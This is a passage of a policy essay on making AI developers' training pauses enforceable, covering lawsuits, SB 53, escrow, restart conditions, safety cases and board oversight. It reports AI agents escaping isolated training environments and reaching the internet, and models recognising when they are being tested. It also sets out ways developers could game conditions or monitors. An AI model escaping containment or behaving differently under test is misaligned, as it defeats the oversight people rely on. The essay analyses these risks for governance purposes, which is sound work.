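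California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Unlike a fixed fine, that remedy grows with the offence, but it isn't enough on its own. If a court takes back exactly the gain G and the probability of detection q is less than 1, the expected penalty is qG, which is smaller than G. The company can still expect to profit from a violation, because it loses only its gain if it is caught.

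The court orders the state is seeking could matter more than either kind of payment. A judge can punish a company for disobeying an order to stop a practice, so a pause written into a court order would have a penalty that a voluntary pause lacks.

Investigations also raise q. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 cases of losing control of its agents in tests but admitted more than 80 to investigators. An attorney general with a subpoena can ask when a training run resumed, though a company may be slow to answer. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

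In an earlier case, the Florida Attorney General accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Florida law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, four times the California figure, according to Open Class Actions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. But that case concerns a product marketed to families, and a company could argue that an announcement about its research schedule sells nothing to consumers. No court appears to have decided whether that argument holds.

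### State frontier-AI laws

California also has a law for frontier developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and only the Attorney General can sue them for violations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

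SB 53 could apply to a pause in two ways. It prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or its compliance with its own framework. According to a California legislative analysis, a large developer also faces a penalty if it fails to comply with its framework.

SB 53's ban on false statements might cover a blog post that said training had stopped when it had not. It would be much harder to apply to a promise that the company meant at the time and broke later, because the original statement was true. A developer could address this by publishing a dated confirmation every week that the pause still holds. If it then quietly restarted training, it would have to either publish a false statement or noticeably stop publishing the confirmations. Even then, the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable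 in the circumstances.

The duty to follow the framework covers a pause only if the framework includes it. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document this duty applies to, not its separate Preparedness Framework, which the company says may go beyond what the law requires. The designated document covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal use that risks a model circumventing oversight. A voluntary halt to a training run, announced in a post, falls largely outside it.

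Moving the promise into that document would help, but OpenAI can amend it. The company presents material changes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days of the update. It could therefore delete a restart condition, resume training the next day and tell the public four weeks later.

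The penalty is also far too small to deter a frontier developer by itself. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation. To reach a P of $2 billion, a court would have to find 2,000 violations and impose the maximum penalty for each.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the break-in at Hugging Face. A likely reason is that legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and the law's loss-of-control category requires death or bodily injury. The reported claims in California's November lawsuit rest on older consumer and nuisance laws.

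California's SB 53 may do more to detect violations than to punish them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Large developers must also send a California agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). These reports could reveal that a company was using a supposedly paused model, though possibly months late.

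A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that penalties for false statements encourage companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. A developer's lawyers might similarly prefer "we are slowing some work" to a dated list of halted runs. To counter this, the law would have to require any company that announces a pause to give a minimum of detail. Companies can also try to change the law. A draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October 2026 would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting, although the company later said it would revise that language.

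### Contracts and money in escrow

A contract can set a larger penalty and define the breach precisely. The other party enforces the contract, so a blog post doesn't create one unless someone has written its terms into a contract.

A rival developer would have a strong reason to enforce the promise, since it suffers directly if the other company cheats. But Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that courts could treat an agreement between competitors to slow development as an illegal restriction of output. If they classed it as a "naked" restriction, meaning one with no other purpose, a safety justification probably wouldn't save it. A contract with a customer, an insurer or a state avoids that problem because it isn't an agreement between competitors. However, American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is out of proportion to the other party's likely loss, and the loss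 from a secret restart is hard to estimate.

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with Bonta that requires, among other things, an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises POLITICO's reporting. A similar agreement could include restart conditions, but none of the commitments reported so far concerns a pause. California's November claims do not appear to be based on the 2025 agreement.

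Escrow makes the penalty easier to collect because the company hands over the money first. Patell and Guest suggest it for states, which would forfeit assets if they broke a commitment and recover them if they kept it. A developer could deposit $2 billion with a trustee for a three-month pause. If the account paid no interest and the developer could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, keeping the promise would cost it about $25 million. If a referee caught it restarting, it would lose all $2 billion. The deposit is a good costly signal because cheating would cost the developer up to 80 times as much as keeping its promise.

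No AI developer is known to have used escrow for this purpose. Patell and Guest acknowledge that such arrangements are largely unprecedented and may fail if the gain from breaking the promise becomes enormous. Like any other penalty, a deposit also deters less when cheating is unlikely to be detected. With a 2% chance of detection, a developer that cheats with $2 billion in escrow has an expected loss of only $40 million.

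### When circumstances change

The main objection to binding a developer is that the developer might have to keep a promise that has become harmful. During a pause, a less careful rival might take the lead, or defenders might urgently need a model that can find the flaws attackers are exploiting. The paused work might also turn out to be necessary for safety research. Karnofsky's view that companies should revise early commitments as they learn also counts against a promise that nobody can change.

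A promise can still include exceptions. A useful exception specifies what event triggers it, what work may resume and who confirms that the event has happened. For example, a developer might reserve the right to resume one defensive project if a government agency certifies an emergency in writing. Using that exception would not be a breach, so it would carry no penalty.

An exception for competition, like the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is much harder to write. A rival's progress raises G, so a broad exception would release the company from its promise just when it is most tempted to restart. Leaving the exception out may not prevent a restart either, because if G rises to $3 billion, a $2 billion penalty is too small to deter one even if detection is certain.

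One solution is to set a smaller penalty for ending the pause openly than for ending it in secret. Suppose a company forfeits $200 million if it announces that it is ending the pause early, and $2 billion if it is caught restarting in secret. With a 15% chance of detection, restarting in secret has an expected cost of $300 million, so a company determined to resume does better to announce it. If the chance of detection falls below 10%, restarting in secret becomes cheaper.

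## Writing the conditions for restarting in advance

Nobody can penalise a company for restarting early unless they can tell what counts as early. That depends on the restart condition, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic usually stated theirs in a sentence or less. A condition that outsiders could hold a company to would settle seven things:

- the activity it covers, including which models and computing clusters
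- the measurement, such as how often agents escape from a test environment
- the threshold, meaning the score or state that counts as enough
- the evidence the developer must produce, such as logs of every test
- the judge who decides whether the evidence meets the threshold
- the publication date, which should come before the developer knows the results
- the rule for changing any of these

Developers often publish a measurement without a threshold. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to help with forbidden hacking), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not say what figure would have delayed the release, so readers could see that Astra had improved but not whether it had met any standard for release.

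The policies behind these decisions have a similar gap. OpenAI defines the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability much more exactly than the point at which it may carry on. A model reaches that level, for example, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risks of such a model even while the company is still developing it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are needed, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

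### Results, work done and judgement

A condition on results requires a model or a safeguard to pass a test. This kind of condition comes closest to what the public wants to know, but a developer can pass in many ways without improving safety. It can choose an easy test, train the model on similar tasks or repeat the test until it gets a pass. A safeguard that passes 30% of the time has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, so the condition must count every attempt.

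Small tests also prove little. If attackers fail to escape 30 times in a row, their true success rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. A model may also behave well only because it has recognised the test, which Astra could do around half the time.

A restart condition that requires work is easier to check than one that requires a result. If a developer promises to isolate its training machines from the internet, an inspector can examine the network to see whether it has. But the developer can install the cheapest version of a safeguard, or configure it badly, and still truthfully say it is in place. It can also do the work in good faith but address the wrong danger.

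A developer doesn't need to game a restart condition that depends on its own judgement, such as "when we are confident", because it can simply declare the condition met. Judgement is still useful because people may notice a problem that no listed test covers. A developer can keep that benefit by treating its doubts as an extra reason to stay paused, while still requiring every test to be passed however confident it is.

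Some promises depend only on a date, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before capabilities research. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the wait is meant to give human researchers time to examine the model. But it ends after 14 days even if they haven't finished or have found something alarming.

### The conditions stated in 2026

The table classifies the conditions known from the year's pauses. None of them is known to have included a rule for changing it.

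| Pause | Condition | Type | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: long-task model | New tests, monitoring and user controls, described after limited access had returned | Work done, with a test of results | Threshold; advance publication |
| OpenAI: research inference | Case-by-case safety review | Judgement | Measurement; threshold; outside judge |
| OpenAI: two-week pause | None published in advance | — | All seven parts |
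| OpenAI: Astra workloads | Move to an environment that meets the new security standard | Work done | Outside judge |
| OpenAI: largest run | Validate safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment | Results | Threshold; outside judge |
| OpenAI: September pause | Close the gap, do more red-teaming and be confident in the added safeguards | Work done and judgement | Passing score for the red-teaming; outside judge |
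| Anthropic: pretraining delay | Satisfactory progress on safety by January | Date and judgement | Measurement; threshold; outside judge |
| Anthropic: release pause | Better classifiers for detecting misuse | Results | Threshold; outside judge |

OpenAI's stated condition for continuing its largest training run shifted from results to completed work. In August, the company wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The reason it gave for restarting was that it had new requirements for the training environment, which is an easier condition to meet.

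In its September condition, OpenAI promised to do more red-teaming but not to achieve any particular result, a distinction a quick reader could miss. Its agents did escape from isolated environments, but OpenAI still met the condition because it had run the tests and then repaired the problems they found. A promise to repeat the tests after the repairs and reach a stated passing score would have been a condition on results.

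Anthropic's release pause is the least documented. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes the company as withholding some newer models from general release until it improves its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests. Any improvement, however small, would satisfy that wording.

### Safety cases

A safety case can bring these parts together in one document. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four components. The scope specifies the system and the setting, including the safeguards and assumptions. The objectives define what "safe enough" means. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports each argument. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

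Industries such as energy and transport adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies had previously followed fixed design rules, which critics said did not push them to examine the safety of the whole system. A safety case requires the developer to argue that it has achieved an outcome, not just that it has completed a list of tasks.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a numerical objective. The developer must show that the chance of its model causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more is below one in ten million per year. The case allows for some later improvement in the model, including extra training that uses up to 10% of the computing used in pretraining. Beyond that, the developer must prepare a new case. A restart condition could set a similar limit, so that a safety case approved for one training run would not cover a much larger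 one.

The paper mainly discusses releasing a model, but its authors say that safety cases could also inform a decision to begin a training run. OpenAI took up that use in a September 2026 post titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In that month's incident, OpenAI's safety case for the run no longer held once an agent had reached the live internet, yet staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. They would have had nothing to debate if the case had stated that the run ends when an assumption proves false.

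The developer usually writes the safety case, chooses the evidence and knows far more than any reviewer. Some critics argue that safety cases therefore create false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments". An argument is shown to be defensible only if someone has challenged it, so a restart condition based on a safety case should name who will challenge it and require the developer to publish its replies.

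### Shared limits based on capability

Each condition so far applies to one company and one pause. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that every frontier developer agree not to cross certain limits until it had reached a stated safety milestone. He suggested measuring the limits partly by perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to each one based on the tokens before it. If there are N tokens and p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

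log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N.

Perplexity is the exponential of this number, and lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. At 0.70, that probability is about 50%. (The typical value here is the geometric mean.)

OpenAI published its models' scores on a private dataset of its internal code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on how to test such models before anyone uses them. He also wants developers to hold off crossing a limit until they have, for example, a successor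 to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Using a score would have an advantage over listing dangerous skills, because developers could track it without guessing which skill will emerge next. But they couldn't use the score to predict how dangerous the next model will be. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

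Perplexity also misses a large part of progress, because reinforcement learning and longer chains of reasoning can make a model much more capable without improving its score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models had improved enormously. A developer could stop just short of the limit and then put all its computing power into reinforcement learning.

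According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objected that different developers' perplexity scores are not directly comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low score does not prove accuracy.

A developer trying to stay within a perplexity limit would want its model to look worse than it is, which is unusual for a benchmark. It could do this by changing how text is divided into tokens. Suppose a model's total prediction error on a file, the sum of the negative logarithms above, is 980. If the file is divided into 1,400 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.70. If the company switches to longer tokens, so that the same file has only 1,225, and the model predicts the file equally well, the log-perplexity rises to 0.80 and the model appears to be well short of the limit. Dividing the error by the number of bytes in the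 file would prevent this, since every company would count the same bytes. The companies would also need to agree on the file, so that nobody could choose a harder one, and keep it secret enough that nobody could train on it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they propose "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. They also propose requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive capability threshold. They say the criteria for the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing.

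That statement lacks several parts of a restart condition. Altman and Brockman give no figure for the first threshold, no way to measure monitorability and no judge. They do not say whether a developer that reaches a threshold must stop pretraining, reinforcement learning or internal use, or what happens if it refuses. They say applying the standards will inevitably take "some degree of judgment", which makes the lack of a judge more serious. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, so these gaps may be temporary.

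Amodei's essay of the same day proposed a legal version. According to Mynavi News, the authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of ability without meeting the matching safety standard. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. The authorities could therefore decide whether the condition had been met and refuse permission if it had not, a power that OpenAI's proposal gives to no one. Mynavi's account of Amodei's plan does not include a way to measure whether the condition is met, though OpenAI's proposal offers a possible measurement.

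### A vague promise rewritten

Suppose that agents have escaped from a developer's training environment and reached the internet. The company stops training and promises, "We will resume when safeguards are sufficient." A fuller version might read as follows:

1. The company has stopped all reinforcement learning and all internal tool use for Model A and anything more capable, on every cluster it owns or rents.
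2. Attackers will make 300 attempts to reach the internet from the training environment, with access to its source code and the help of Model A.
3. The company may resume if, in every successful attempt, its monitors raise an alarm and stop the job within 15 minutes.
4. The company will hand over complete logs of every attempt, including any that it abandons.
5. A named outside evaluator will decide whether the company has passed and will publish the decision before training resumes.
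6. The company is publishing this condition today, before testing begins.
7. The company may make the test stricter at any time. To make it easier, it needs the evaluator's agreement, must give 30 days' notice and must publish the old and new wording together.

If none of the 300 escape attempts succeeds undetected, the true rate of undetected escapes is probably below 1% per attempt. But if the agents in training try as hard to escape as the attackers did, a run with 100,000 task attempts could still contain up to 1,000 undetected escapes, so the company might need a much larger test.

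A cynical developer could pass without falsifying anything, because the condition refers to "the training environment" without saying which one. The developer could build a small, heavily guarded cluster and run all 300 attempts there. It could then resume training on its main cluster, where the network rules are looser, and truthfully announce that the evaluator had signed.

The amendment would require the test to run on the same clusters, with the same settings, that the company will use for training. The evaluator should choose where each attempt happens. The pass should also lapse if the company changes the isolation, network rules or monitoring, because otherwise it could tighten its security for the test and relax it afterward.

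That creates a practical problem, since engineers at a large developer may change such settings every day and cannot repeat 300 attacks each time. The condition could instead require the company to send the evaluator a log of changes, with a smaller retest every week and a full one after any major change. Someone still has to judge which changes are major, but under the rewritten condition that person is outside the company and has a much narrower question to decide.

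Other loopholes would remain, and the company might, for example, describe its next model as less capable than Model A unless the condition defined capability by a test score. thezvi has a similar worry about mandatory risk reports. He writes that he does not know how to specify one that a determined company would find difficult to game, and suggests that, at best, outsiders can notice when a company is not acting in the spirit of the exercise. Detailed wording helps them notice, because a company that tests one cluster and trains on another leaves a record of two different clusters. If the company only had to be "confident", outsiders would have nothing to compare.

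### Changing the rules

Even a well-written condition is worth little if the company can rewrite it under pressure. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared three companies' policies, noted that they set conditions for halting development and that the companies might update the policies as they learned more. Both features are reasonable, but a policy with both needs a rule about which version applies to a pause that has already begun.

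OpenAI added its exception for rivals' releases in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements", as quoted by AI News. It said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and assess whether the adjustment would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

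There is a serious argument for such a clause. If anyone can already use a dangerous model from a careless company, strict limits on a similar model from a careful company may prevent little harm. The argument is much weaker for a paused training run, because a rival's release does not fix a training environment that agents can escape from, and a second company with the same weakness adds a second source of danger.

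The clause could also make each company's standards depend on those of the least careful company. Suppose one developer relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival, and a third developer then relaxes its own, citing the first. All of them can claim to be slightly more careful than somebody else while the general standard falls. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the exception applies, because it is the one that confirms the risks have changed.

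Anthropic went further when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not necessarily pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

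The company's reasoning is coherent, but it makes the promise to pause weakest in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The blog Tech Trenches made a related objection to Anthropic's June pledge, which would have applied only if every rival slowed down too, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Anthropic's November delay did not depend on its rivals.

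thezvi raises a different problem, which is that a company can have more than one set of rules. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it, and he takes this as proof that the company will submit one document for the law and use another "for real" if it needs to. There can be good legal reasons for a separate document. But a restart condition should specify which document it belongs to, or a company could amend one and point to the other.

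Companies could solve much of the amendment problem with a rule about timing. They could still revise their policies for future pauses, but they could not apply a looser test to a pause already under way unless an outside judge agreed. A company that had learned something during the pause could take the evidence to the judge. If it changed the test without doing so, outsiders would have good reason to suspect it had failed the old one.

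### The Davis-Besse checklist

Nuclear regulators have used written restart conditions for decades. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse power plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining was left to hold back the pressurised water. The plant was already shut down for refuelling, so regulators had to decide what its operator, FirstEnergy, would have to do before restarting it.

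Within days of the discovery, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recorded in a letter that FirstEnergy would not restart the reactor without NRC approval. The NRC then set up a special oversight panel, which published a restart checklist that August. The checklist covered the causes of the damage, the condition of safety equipment, safety programmes, management and staff performance, the plant's readiness to operate, outstanding licensing questions and the commitments in the March letter. The panel discussed progress with the company at public meetings and revised the checklist as inspectors found new problems.

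FirstEnergy replaced the damaged lid early in the shutdown. If repairing the hole had been the only condition, the company might have restarted the plant in 2002. But the checklist also required it to explain why its staff had missed the corrosion for years and to show that they would handle the next warning better. Inspectors still found weaknesses in the operators' performance in December 2003, and the company had to do more work. The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004, about two years after the discovery, and ordered outside assessments of the plant's operations, engineering and safety culture every year for five years.

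Much of the checklist consisted of questions about whether something was "adequate", a word no more precise than OpenAI's "sufficiently". The checklist worked better because the regulator decided what was adequate, had to give its reasons in public, and had the legal power to keep the reactor off. The written list also prevented the company from treating the most visible repair as the whole job. OpenAI's September condition was closer to the narrow version, since it concentrated on the gap the agent had used and other ways out of the environment. The published condition did not mention the staff's delay in stopping the run, which was a different kind of failure.

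A public regulator is no guarantee either. Before anyone found the corrosion, the NRC had wanted plants like Davis-Besse inspected by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced that decision. The NRC also had decades of experience with reactors and understood how acid corrodes steel, while nobody has a comparable understanding of why a model tries to escape.

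### Failures that nobody expected

That difference leads to the main objection to writing restart conditions in advance, which is that nobody can specify what an unfamiliar failure will require. OpenAI's experience in July supports this objection. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used those failures to build new tests. A condition written in June would have relied on the old tests, and the model could have passed them while remaining just as dangerous.

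A fixed condition can also do harm. Staff may spend weeks meeting a requirement that no longer matters while a more serious problem goes unaddressed. Karnofsky, who compares early safety commitments to the rough first version of a product, thinks waiting for risk management to mature could take decades. If companies had to write a perfect condition before every pause, they might announce fewer pauses.

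"In advance" can mean before the failure or before the developer knows whether its repair works. A developer cannot write the right test until it has seen the failure, but writing the test before it knows whether the repair works still stops it from adjusting the test to fit the result. The NRC wrote its conditions after the failure at Davis-Besse, where it established within days that the restart needed its approval and took five months to publish the checklist.

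A developer could settle the parts of a condition that don't depend on the failure now, including who will judge a restart, how soon after a halt it will publish a test, how much notice it will give before resuming and how it may change the wording. After a failure, it would only have to decide the activity, the measurement, the threshold and the evidence. If it promised to publish those within 14 days, for example, outsiders could tell when it was late. If that is too soon to write an exact test, a safety case could state the required outcome first and leave the method open. Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases for future systems partly because very specific commitments may not suit models that people still understand poorly.

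A test based on one failure may be too narrow to catch the next. Before restoring access to the long-task model, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new monitoring switched on. The monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be low in severity. The replay was a sensible way to check that the company had dealt with known problems, but it couldn't show how well the monitoring would handle new ones. OpenAI also judged the severity of the missed actions after seeing them, so it did not have to say in advance how severe a missed action would need to be to keep the model switched off.

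To cover what a replay leaves out, a developer could have someone else choose attacks that its engineers have not seen for part of the test. It could also publish a list of questions it cannot yet answer and say which must be resolved before it restarts. Karnofsky suggests that critics judge companies partly by whether they list such questions and eventually resolve them. If OpenAI had published a list in August, readers could have seen on 28 August which alignment questions it had answered before restarting its largest run.

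## Giving a board or trust power over the restart

A developer can leave the decision on whether it has met its restart condition to its board, a board committee, or a separate trust with power over the board. How much this restrains the managers depends on whether that body must be told of a restart, can reverse it, or must approve it first.

Suppose managers want to resume a training run on Monday and the board next meets three weeks later. If the board only has a right to be told, the managers send it an email and start the run. If the board can reverse their decision, the run still starts on Monday and continues until enough directors have read the evidence and voted to stop it. By then the model may be more capable than before the pause, and stopping again would waste three weeks of work. If the board has to approve the restart first, the chips stay idle until it does, so this is the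 only one of the three powers that keeps the pause in place when the board does nothing.

An approval right can lose this advantage if its terms are weak. If a company treats 48 hours of silence as consent, a busy board will let restarts through. A part-time board also can't examine every job. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its halted workloads one at a time, which is work for full-time staff. A board could instead approve the security standard and the restart of the largest runs, and leave staff to check smaller jobs against the standard.

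### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports.

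The advisory group has little independence. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. They can also decide without it, because in OpenAI's words the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The full board can reverse a decision, so under the framework alone, a restart goes ahead unless the board steps in.

The framework does have one rule about stopping. If a model reaches the Critical level of cybersecurity ability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI does not need the committee to confirm that it has done so. In August, OpenAI said it would update the framework. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy campaign that tracks OpenAI's promises to state attorneys general, pointed out that OpenAI had restarted its largest run without first adding those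 safeguards to the framework.

The committee began with less authority than it has now. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, Altman was one of its four members, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). He left in September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*). That month the board passed a resolution giving the committee oversight of safety and security in model development and deployment.

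### What the attorneys general secured in 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for commitments, including that the Safety and Security Committee would stay with the nonprofit.

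The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the commitment that matters most for a restart. The company and the nonprofit agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. This right may be no stronger than the power of reversal in the framework, although it sounds stronger. The memorandum describes it as "consistent with current practice", and the framework in force at the time left final decisions to OpenAI's leaders. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, according to Fortune (2025). The contract might show whether managers must wait for the committee's agreement, but OpenAI has not published it.

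It is also unclear whether the committee can block training. Its approval right refers to its oversight of "model development and deployment", and training is part of development, so restarting a dangerous run appears to need approval. The memorandum separately lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This provision does not mention halting a training run. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) uses almost the same words about release and does not mention an approval right.

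The committee can therefore clearly block a release. It can probably block a training restart too, if the unpublished contract follows the memorandum. OpenAI could still argue that resuming a repaired run is an ordinary research decision, because it has never publicly said what it counts as a "safety and security" action.

The undertakings also require the company's directors to consider only its mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. A director who voted to restart because the delay was costing money would break that rule. The memorandum applies the rule to the board and the committee, but not to the managers who decide first.

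California can take a dispute over the memorandum to court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone. But OpenAI can change the committee's authority without the Attorney General's consent, as long as it gives him advance notice. It has no duty to tell the public about the change.

Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. But Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

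Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging but notes that outsiders don't know when or why the committee acted. The delays were to releases, so they don't show that the committee has ever delayed a training run.

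### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company.

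Christiano sits only on the nonprofit's board, which makes him more independent of the business. Before him, Kolter was the only director in that position, and OpenAI had promised Delaware and California a second within a year. Christiano appears to satisfy Delaware's version of the promise. California's version calls for a "current" director, so it is less clear that a newcomer counts.

Christiano's appointment gave the committee another member who can judge technical evidence about a restart. The announcement did not give the committee any new power or mention new staff or a duty to publish decisions. In his government role, Christiano will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, so he can't use that job to check what the company tells the committee.

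### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors, but it has no published right to approve a restart. The Trust is an independent body designed for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and its power over the board comes from a special class of stock, Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the Trust would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. According to Anthropic, Trust-appointed directors became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

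If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to resume pretraining too early, they could advise the board and the company's leaders, which Anthropic describes as part of their role. If the leaders disagreed, the trustees would have to persuade their appointed directors to order the managers to wait, or replace those directors with others who would. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. Meanwhile, the managers could resume training.

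The Trust has had a similarly limited role in safety policy. Under Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, the board approved changes "in consultation with" the Trust, so trustees could object to a change but not veto it. When the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decided to go ahead with a more capable model, they had to share their decision with the board and the Trust before proceeding. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and no published account describes the Trust gaining a veto.

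Anthropic's listing in November 2026 left the Trust's power over the board intact and gave the founders most of the other votes. Founder LLC, which the seven co-founders run by majority vote, holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* calculates that public investors share the remaining 49.9%. Founder LLC can also vote on directors other than the Trust's, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

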